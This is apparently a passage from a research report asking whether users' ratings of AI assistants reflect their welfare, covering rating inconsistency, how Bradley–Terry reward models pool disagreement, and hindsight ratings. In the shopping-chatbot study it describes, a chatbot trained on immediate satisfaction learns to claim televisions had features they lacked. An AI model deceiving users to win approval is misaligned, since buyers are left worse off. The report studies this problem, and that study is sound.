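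After the opening prompt, a participant saw up to four answers from different models and rated each on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, and in each later turn the participant rated two answers from that model. A rating therefore had a small consequence for the person who gave it, which is unusual for paid ratings.

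Kirk and colleagues call these scores "contextual preferences". They avoid the economists' term "revealed preference" because it implies assumptions that allow someone to infer preferences from choices, and they didn't want to suggest that those assumptions applied to their scores. "Contextual preference" means only that a particular person gave an answer a particular score, among the alternatives shown and at that point in the conversation.

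Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was that an AI model be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite model had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had mattered in their choice. These two later sets of ratings correlated closely with each other, except for safety, but only weakly with what participants had said beforehand. Kirk and colleagues note that the conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain this. Even so, the scores are a poor guide to what the same people say they want from an assistant in general.

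PRISM also differs from ordinary use in ways that matter for advice. The researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length wouldn't influence the scores. That is enough room to tell Nora she is right, but hardly enough to explore why her sister stayed away. And although participants chose their own topics, they talked to the models because they were paid to, and many may have had no decision to make.

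### The same greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rating often may not reflect any attitude the rater has, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. They draw on a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found little correlation on several issues. Many people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases people have some basis for a preference but form it on the spot, so a 90% survival rate attracts them more than the equivalent 10% death rate.

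Ghafouri and colleagues could look for this in PRISM because some participants had rated nearly the same thing more than once. They found 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", which was "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

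The 20% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65. PRISM asked people to score different answers to the same prompt, and it isn't inconsistent to give different answers different scores. The paper also contains a very different count for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs, or 55%, and that figure isn't a reliable estimate either.

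The better evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same and the scores still differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand:

| What they took the inconsistency to be | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 (57%) | The greeting |
| Constructed preference: several reasonable ways to judge | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
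| Measurement artefact: confusion or carelessness | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer that agreed with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure for non-attitudes covers only 44 cases that the researchers picked because they were inconsistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say themselves that it gives no rate for ratings in general. Sorting the cases also involved a good deal of judgement. The researchers called something a non-attitude partly because they couldn't think of any preference a person might have about it, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up in that group. Some of these scores may have simpler explanations. For example, a person might rate a greeting lower when a livelier one appears beside it.

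Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, while 26 were pleasantries or factual questions, so the cases also don't show that people are least consistent about the things that matter most. If people are inconsistent mainly about trivial messages such as "Hello", that is fairly reassuring for someone who wants to know about Nora's welfare.

The researchers' other dataset, PluriHarms, is more worrying. For this dataset, 100 annotators had rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. The percentage is rough, because there were only three pairs and one researcher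 decided which requests were equivalent. But those two scores can hardly both reflect a considered view.

Such inconsistency matters less if it is random, because random ratings only dilute the evidence. In the earlier example, a thumbs up raised the probability that an answer was good from 50% to 67%. If users pressed a button at random in half of all cases, a thumbs up would still raise it to 59%.

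In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistency wasn't just random noise. When the researchers simulated small panels and left out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority view of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of annotators therefore affects the result, but this doesn't show that the stricter annotators were right, because people can be consistently too strict.

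### Checking whether a rating means anything

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers build checks into the collection of ratings:

- **Time:** show the annotator the same item again later. Very different scores suggest a non-attitude.
- **Wording:** ask for the same thing in different words. If the score changes, the annotator may be reacting to the words.
- **Order:** swap the two answers. If the annotator now picks the other one, they may be taking a shortcut, such as choosing whichever comes first.
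- **Related items:** see whether the annotator takes a similar position on different items that involve the same value.

A basic version would repeat 5 to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Repeating 5% would add an estimated $250 to a job that costs $5,000. None of the checks would catch annotators who interpret the task differently from each other but apply their interpretations consistently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they could disagree about Nora's two answers every time and still pass every check.

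One objection they consider is that better statistics could handle the problem, since a model of annotators' errors can include how unreliable each person is. They accept that such models exist, but reply that a developer should discard a rating with no preference behind it and might learn something from one that depends on the wording. This seems right, although a developer would need repeated ratings to tell the two kinds apart, and most datasets don't have them.

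Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattentive annotators don't fully explain the inconsistencies in ratings. Inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and these people's background and personality explain almost none of the differences in consistency. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by screening out a few bad annotators. The paper also argues that repeating even a small number of items would help, in response to the objection that full testing costs too much.

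They concede more to the remaining objections. They accept that errors may average out over many ratings, but doubt this when the errors lean one way. Human ratings may become less important as developers use other signals. Nobody yet knows how common these problems are across the datasets that companies use, or whether removing inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who picks the same answer 75% of the time has a weak preference that may be worth training on.

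### How the question changes the rating

Developers can also change the ratings they get without changing what people care about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed this with a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. It loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules before comparing pairs of short paths, so the researchers knew what they were supposed to value.

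There are at least two sensible ways to compare paths. One is to count the points the vehicle has collected so far. The other is to ask how well it was driven, given where it could have gone. A path that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination does well on the first count and badly on the second. The researchers tried to push people towards one method or the other:

| What the researchers changed | Participants per group | What happened |
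|---|---|---|
| Displayed the points or the quality of the driving beside each path | 39 to 43 | Preferences shifted towards whichever number was on display, though nobody told participants to use it |
| Trained participants to use one method | 10 | Preferences shifted towards that method |
| Trained participants, then moved them to a different game | 10 | Training in counting points carried over, but training in judging the driving did not |
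| Changed only the question | 9 | A small shift towards points, and no clear shift towards quality of driving |

The last experiment compared a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", with two alternatives, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" When the researchers repeated it in a version of the game that involved chance, neither alternative had a clear effect in the intended direction, and one pushed people towards a method it wasn't meant to encourage. The groups were small, and comparing paths in a game is quite different from comparing advice. The evidence that wording matters is therefore much weaker than the evidence that training and displayed information matter.

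However, the distinction between immediate outcomes and good decisions applies to advice. The approving answer has a good immediate outcome because it makes Nora feel better, but the cautious one may reflect better judgement. A developer who asks "Which answer do you prefer?" leaves each rater to decide which of these two qualities to rate, then trains on the ratings as if everyone had used the same criterion.

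What people are used to can also affect their ratings. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog. The dog was scripted to behave badly, passably or well in the first two rounds, and passably in the third. People tended to reward the passable behaviour if the dog had been bad before, and to punish it otherwise. If people rate assistants in the same way, a plain and honest answer could get a thumbs up from someone whose last assistant was useless and a thumbs down from someone whose last assistant praised all their ideas.

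## How many people's ratings become one score

A developer who trains on Nora's click also trains on clicks from thousands of other people, some of whom would have picked the cautious answer. The reward model still has to give each answer a single score. Even if every click perfectly showed what was good for the person who made it, the model could give the higher score to an answer that leaves people worse off overall.

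### What the Bradley–Terry formula does with disagreement

The formula that links scores to ratings is usually the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded ratings as probable as possible. With just two answers, if a share p of the ratings favour A, the fitted gap is ln(p/(1 − p)).

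Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the formula allows for noise in people's choices. If one person compared A and B a hundred times and picked A seventy times, it would be reasonable to say that they lean towards A and sometimes pick B by mistake. But a developer gets the same 70% from a hundred people of whom seventy would always pick A and thirty would always pick B, and the formula treats both cases alike. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the fitted scores describe a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's ratings at once.

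Suppose that ten users ask whether to send an angry message, and answer A tells them to send it while answer B tells them to wait. Seven of them would be 1 unit of welfare better off with A, because they would feel relieved to have expressed their anger. The other three would be 10 units worse off, because they would lose someone they love. Suppose also that all ten know this and prefer the answer that is better for them. A then wins 70% of the comparisons, and its score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But total welfare is 23 units lower with A, because the seven gain 7 units in total and the three lose 30.

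If the three had lost only 1 unit each, total welfare would have been 4 units higher with A. The ratings and scores would have been the same, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

The 70% is also weak evidence about any particular user. It is the chance that someone drawn at random from the ten is better off with A, but Nora wasn't drawn at random. If she is one of the other three, A is bad for her however many people like it. Someone who knew that she had kept quiet for years, or that her sister never forgives anything, could judge much better which group she is in.

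Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a company trains an assistant to help high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for students from low-income families. After the company trains on their ratings, the assistant mentions the grants less often. This saves most users a few seconds, but some of the others may never find out how they could afford college.

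Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooled scores do rank answers by average welfare if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with a mild condition on its shape. This could be roughly true of explanations of a spreadsheet formula, where tastes differ a little about every version, but it isn't true when one answer helps most people slightly and is disastrous for a few. The researchers show that in general no method can recover the order of average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

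### How a third answer changes the winner

With more than two answers, the result can also depend on which other answers people rated. Suppose the answers are to send the message (A), wait until morning (B) or never send it (C). Three people rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so many people would say that A should win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count instead. This is a voting rule that, with three options, gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for a last place:

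| Answer | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: send it | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B: wait until morning | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C: never send it | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B scores highest because all five people prefer it to C, which brings it to seven wins in ten comparisons, while A has six wins in ten. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's. That difference implies that 58% of people should prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A. One score per answer can't reproduce all three pairwise results, so the fitted scores only approximate them.

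The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited data, picks pairs of answers uniformly at random and lets the reward model give any answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions, but an answer that is nobody's first choice can probably still change which answer wins. In the example, A would have won if the developer had never generated C, which nobody wants most. Whether the assistant learns to tell people like Nora to send the message can therefore depend on which bad answers happened to be in the batch.

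The Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the three who like A pretend to prefer C to B, A still gets 6 points, but B drops from 7 to 4 and C gets 5, so A wins. Most paid annotators have no reason to do this, but those who want to instil a norm might.

B may still have been the right winner, since everyone ranked it first or second, while two people ranked A last. If A would leave those two 10 units worse off than B would, and the other three 1 unit better off, B is better by 17 units in total. Borda picked the better option here only by chance, because it would also have picked B if all five had cared equally.

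### When everyone agrees and the score doesn't

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two standards from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Pareto optimality requires that an answer everyone prefers to another rank above it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it.

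Ge and colleagues represent each answer as a fixed list of numbers called features, which might include how warm the answer is and how cautious. Training adjusts only the weight the reward model gives each feature, and an answer's score is the weighted sum of its features. They prove that fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry formula, or with a wide range of similar formulas, can break both rules.

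The proof uses three answers, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each, a′, b′ and c′. A majority ranks them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The rest rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The two groups disagree about every pair except c and c′, where everyone prefers c′. The fitting procedure selects the weights that best fit the big disagreements, and those weights score c above c′. There are too few weights to also fit the small, unanimous preference.

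Violating Pareto optimality is bad on any view that treats preferences as evidence of welfare, because if everyone is right that c′ is better for them, then c is worse for all of them. Majority consistency is harder to defend on these grounds. In the case of the ten users, following the majority loses 23 units, so a reward model that broke this rule could leave people better off.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. A reward model that can give any answer any score, as in the Borda result, won't overrule a unanimous preference. Large reward models learn their own features from data, so they are less constrained than the model in the proof. The proof doesn't show how often real reward models overrule unanimous preferences.

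### How much welfare a score can lose

Gölz and colleagues ask how bad the loss can get. They use utility, a number from 0 to 1, for how good an answer is for a user. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any assistant could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the best possible average utility.

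They assume that each user follows their own Bradley–Terry formula, so people who barely care often pick the answer that is slightly worse for them. The ratings then carry some information about how much better one answer is for a user, which they did not in the example of the ten users. If those ten users rated this way, with welfare as the score in the formula, the seven would pick A only 73% of the time and the three would almost never pick it. A would win 51% of comparisons instead of 70%, and its lead would shrink from 0.85 to about 0.05. A would still lead, and raising the three users' loss from 10 units to 100 would change almost nothing, because they already pick B almost every time.

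How much gets lost depends on a number β, which says how reliably people pick the answer with the higher utility. The best distortion that any method can guarantee, if each user rates one pair and there are many possible answers, is

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

RLHF can do worse than this. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of this number if nothing limits how far training can change the assistant. For three values of β, the bounds are:

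| β | How often a user picks the better answer when the difference is as large as possible | Best guarantee of any method | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable at picking what is better for them. If someone always picks the better option, even when the difference is tiny, their choices don't show how much better it is.

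The worst case is similar to the Pell Grants. Suppose β = 10, and just under 5% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining users get nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. Every answer, including the special one, then wins exactly half of its comparisons. A developer could therefore find the special answer only by luck, even though its average utility is five times as high as that of any other.

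The usual limit on how far training can change the assistant can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β. This happens when most of the comparisons involve an answer that the limit almost never lets the assistant give. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of accuracy on the answers the assistant can choose between.

These are worst cases, not estimates of what ChatGPT loses. They also apply to utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1, with the same β for everyone. Gölz and colleagues therefore assume, as we did in the example of the ten users, that it is meaningful to say an answer matters more to one person than to another.

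### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing units

One might hope that mathematics could justify adding people's preferences together without that assumption. The best-known attempt is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes it as the seminal work on combining preferences under risk. It has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles fit expected utility theory, so they can be represented by a utility for each outcome, weighted by its probability.
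2. The preferences of society, or of whoever decides on its behalf, fit the theory too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus perhaps a constant:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

This result is striking because its conditions don't involve adding anything up. Roughly, it holds because an expected value is a weighted sum, and only another weighted sum preserves that structure.

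Ratings don't provide the individual utilities that the theorem needs. Those utilities come from choices between gambles. To find out how much Nora cares about her sister, one would have to know, for example, what risk of a permanent break she would accept for the chance of an apology. Her choice between two texts doesn't provide that information. In most datasets, the developer also can't tell which clicks came from the same person, so there are no individual utilities to add.

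The bigger problem is that the theorem doesn't fix the weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that a person's utilities can be multiplied by any positive number and still represent the same preferences. If the utilities of the three users who lose 10 units were divided by 10, each would lose 1, and A would come out 4 units ahead instead of 23 behind, with no change in anyone's preferences. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't give everyone equal weight unless the scale of each person's utility means something, and that choice data can't give it meaning because they contain no information on intensity. The ratings alone therefore can't show that A is worse overall. Someone also has to judge that losing a sister is a greater loss than the relief of sending a message is a gain, although that judgement is easy to make.

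*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem also fails if people assign different probabilities to outcomes. Two annotators might want the same thing for Nora but rate her answers differently because only one of them thinks sisters usually forgive. Even if these problems could be fixed, the result would be a sum of preferences, which is not the same as total welfare.

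Researchers have tried to measure more directly how strongly people prefer one answer to another. The sliders in the PRISM dataset let people rate one answer far above another. But Kirk and colleagues concede that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are, since one person's 60 may be another's 80. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks people how much they would pay to get one answer instead of another. Money is a common unit, but $20 means more to a poor student than to a rich one, so the method would presumably give the rich student's preferences more weight.

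*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose. A quick choice suggests a strong preference, and a slow one suggests a weak preference. In theory, this lets a developer recover the average preference of anonymous raters who disagree. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, which seems doubtful when people differ in how carefully they read. It could also mislead in Nora's case, since she may click quickly out of fury.

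### Whose ratings go in

The developer also decides who rates. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of this choice using the PRISM data. They drew a random panel of raters and picked the language model in the dataset that the panel scored highest on average. They then imposed that model on a whole population and looked at how the population had rated it. They repeated this many times to compare different ways of drawing the panel.

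Some panels were representative of the US or the UK and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white or all 45 or older. Kirk and colleagues call the outcome "welfare", but both of their measures depend on ratings. One is the average score of the chosen model, and the other is how often people picked its answer as the best of those they were shown.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. In the US sample, all-male panels did worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels seemed to do better than representative panels for the US population on average, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred them, but their choices left non-white people worse off.

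In the US sample, no model was the favourite of most people who saw it. The best model was the favourite of 45%, usually when shown beside three others. That is well above the roughly 25% expected if people chose at random.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters affects whose tastes an assistant suits. It shows less about welfare in the ordinary sense, since nobody checked whether people's lives went better with the models they rated highly. A hundred people like Nora might choose a model that others like her would enjoy but later regret using.

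### Would another voting rule help?

If the Borda count is the problem, a developer could use a different rule. Ge and colleagues propose one based on the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. Their version fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the answer with the most such wins that the reward model can put there. It never ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers to it, and it satisfies both of their standards. A smaller change may be enough, since *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that weighting the comparisons differently in ordinary Bradley–Terry training can also satisfy both.

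Gölz and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback. This method looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. It has the best guarantee in the table above, and keeps it when there is a limit on how far training can change the assistant.

In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it lets one person dictate the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that these conditions include respecting unanimous preferences and ranking A against B based only on how people rank those two. The Borda count fails the second condition, which is why the answer "never send it" could affect which of the other two ranked higher.

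The choice of rule matters less for welfare than it seems. A better rule can treat votes more fairly, but the votes don't record how much was at stake for the people who cast them. In the example of ten users choosing between two answers, the Borda count, Copeland and Nash learning all pick A. In the example of five voters, Copeland and Nash learning would pick A where Borda picked B, but A would be the wrong choice if the two people who ranked it last had a great deal to lose.

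### Would it help to model the disagreement?

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. The range is narrow for an answer that everyone finds moderately good and wide for one that some people love and others hate. The developer can then look into answers with wide ranges, or train the assistant to avoid answers whose range extends to very low scores.

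They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model was not given labels showing which standard each annotator had used. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained, and the result was 0.89 for one half of the data, 0.77 for the other, and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop indicates that the model had detected that people were judging by different standards.

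The researchers also gave the models prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One distributional model did so 32% of the time when the researchers used its average scores, but 13% when they used the bottom of each range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66% with either method, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

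This is useful for advice like Nora's. A developer who saw a wide range for "send it" would have a reason to make the assistant ask a question before answering. But the ranges come from the same comparisons, so the proof that comparisons can't reveal average welfare applies to them too. The model can show that people disagree about an answer without showing which side has more to lose. Caution can also be the wrong response. An assistant that avoided every answer whose range included low scores might never tell anyone to leave a bad marriage.

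### One reward model per person

The most direct reply is to stop pooling the ratings. If the seven users get A and the three get B, everyone gets the answer that is better for them, so nobody has to compare one person's loss with another's gain. Total welfare is 7 units higher than if everyone had got B, and 30 units higher than if everyone had got A.

Training a separate reward model for each user would need far too many ratings. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer. A developer uses ratings from many people to learn a small set of shared scoring functions, then represents each person by how much weight they give to each function. According to earlier work that Freedman cites, ten comparisons can then be enough to estimate a new person's weights. Ten may be too few for someone who rates as inconsistently as some of PRISM's participants did.

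A middle course is to adapt answers to groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Their method used one simulated comparison per person and the person's membership in overlapping groups, such as parents or people who work from home. Distortion for the worst-off group (lower is better) was 1.08 with their method, 1.12 when coffees were handed out at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Nash learning had raised the average by serving some groups badly.

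The experiment suggests that typical losses are much smaller than the worst-case bounds, which were infinite in the setting Brodkey and colleagues used. But they treated ratings as welfare, which is more plausible for coffee than for family quarrels. They also prove that the worst-case bound does not change if knowing people's groups gives no information about their preferences. Knowing that Nora works from home, for example, is unlikely to show whether she should send the message.

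Some decisions can't be made separately for each person. A developer has to choose how the assistant treats someone it knows nothing about, and much advice affects people who never rated anything, such as Nora's sister. Freedman therefore uses the personal reward models as a jury. The assistant drafts several answers, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. She prefers instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place rankings, because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result, and language models often produce near-copies. This makes the pooling visible, so people can argue about who is on the jury and how it votes. In her simulations, either could change the outcome substantially. Because it is still a vote, however, seven jurors with little to gain can outvote three with a lot to lose.

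When an assistant can give different people different answers, a personal reward model removes the errors that come from pooling but keeps the errors in that person's own ratings. If Nora tends to pick whichever answer takes her side, her personal model will learn this tendency more accurately than a pooled model would, because ratings from people who prefer caution no longer pull the score the other way.

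## Whether immediate ratings predict later well-being

Nora chooses the approving answer before she sends the message, so she doesn't yet know how her sister will reply or what the reply will lead to. Even if she tries to pick the answer that is better for her, she has to predict which one that is.

The timing of a rating hardly matters when the user can see the result at once. The woman with 3,000 holiday photos can run the program before she rates it. But a man who asks whether to take a job in another city rates the answer within a minute, moves in two months, and may need a year to find out whether he likes it there. His rating is good evidence of his welfare only if it predicts how that year goes.

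People often misjudge how advice will turn out, but random mistakes would only make their ratings weaker evidence. A more serious problem is that the answer itself can change the user's forecast. An assistant can earn a thumbs up by giving advice that turns out well or by convincing the user that it will, and the user can't yet tell the difference. One remedy is to ask again later for a hindsight rating, which is given after the rater has seen what followed from the answer.

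### Happy customers with the wrong television

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with a chatbot that helps people shop. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

Foresight value = Σ b(s) × EU(s)

Hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as one in which a television has the resolution the shopper needs, and EU(s) is the shopper's expected utility in that state. After the conversation, the shopper assigns s a probability of b(s), while a separate simulation assigns it a probability of P(s). The chatbot's words can change b(s) but not P(s).

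Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one −1, and that the television on offer has a 20% chance of being suitable. If the chatbot's sales talk makes the shopper 95% sure that it is suitable, the foresight value of buying is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. A shopper who rates the conversation immediately bases the rating on the foresight value.

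The training method works like this:

1. The researchers create a shop with three products of one type, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer can't.
2. A language model plays a customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. It questions the chatbot and then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, and the customer learns, for example, whether the product has the feature.
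4. The simulated customer compares two such encounters and picks the one with the better service. For ordinary RLHF, it picks before learning the outcome.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

The study measured the chatbot's real value to customers with a score called true utility. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest suitable television costs $600 gives a score of 0.75.

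When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When they trained it on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true utility rose together, and the chatbot would admit that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

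Simulated customers might not behave like people, so Liang and colleagues also tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 human participants. Each participant received a requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The study used this choice to measure regret.

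| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both chatbots, although one left people much worse off. With the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, people who were more satisfied at first also tended to get higher true utility, but with the other chatbot there was no significant correlation. How well a rating predicts the outcome therefore depends partly on how honest the assistant is.

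This is good evidence about shopping, but it is harder to apply to personal advice. The participants didn't need a television, and the researchers told them what to look for. The outcome was also a fact that someone could look up, whereas any simulation of how Nora's sister will react would be a guess.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the assistant gains nothing by distorting answers that don't affect the simulated outcome. This removes a motive for deception, but if the simulation wrongly assumed that sisters usually forgive each other, training would still teach the assistant to recommend angry messages. The researchers accept that simple simulations may not be enough for situations that unfold in many stages.

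### Four weeks with a warm assistant

A larger trial, led by the same researcher as PRISM, followed people for a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one language model, which differed in how much they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user. They did this by adding a set of numbers to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, as the model produced text. Replies from the relationship-seeking versions included jokes, expressions of emotion and claims of personal experiences, while those from the relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal.

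The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK politics. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher on engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had become a little bored with the warm versions and had come to like the cold ones more. Developers usually collect ratings in single conversations, when warm assistants look best.

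Before and after the month, participants also answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection. People who had talked to the warm versions did no better than those who had talked to the cold ones. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more during each conversation, but this advantage faded too.

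Ratings of engagingness therefore did not predict well-being in this trial, which is better than if higher ratings had predicted lower well-being. At least on these measures, nobody was worse off for having the assistant that people found more engaging.

Ratings of helpfulness did better. The warm and cold versions' average ratings were within a quarter of a point of each other, and the gap didn't change much over the month. So people who found a warm assistant more engaging didn't mistake this for usefulness. Participants also rated emotional conversations about 4 points less helpful on average than political ones, although they had found the emotional ones more engaging at first. Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

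Helpfulness ratings agreed with the questionnaires in both comparisons. This is encouraging for developers who want to keep using ratings, and it suggests they should ask whether an answer helped rather than which answer people prefer. But the evidence is weak, since one comparison found no difference and the other found a tiny one. Asking about helpfulness also wouldn't have protected the television buyers, who would have called the chatbot helpful because they believed what it told them.

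### Liking an assistant and wanting more of it

Developers might try to correct for misleading ratings by looking at what users do, such as whether they keep coming back to an assistant. Kirk and colleagues give a reason to doubt that return visits show the assistant is doing users good. They use a distinction from psychology between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (being motivated to seek it out). These usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that he no longer enjoys much.

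Participants grew more attached to the models while the warm versions lost some of their appeal. Each week, the researchers asked how sad people felt when the conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month, and did so faster among people who had a warm version, even though they felt less understood by the model over time. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by about 6 points compared with people who had a cold version.

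At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to do so as people in a parallel study who had talked to a model only once, though the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random.

Participants varied a good deal around the average. Liking and wanting rose together for 45% of participants and fell together for 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues see as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern.

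A developer who replaced ratings with a count of return visits would measure how much users want to use the assistant instead of how much they like it. In this trial, neither wanting nor liking indicated that people were better off.

### Most people followed the advice

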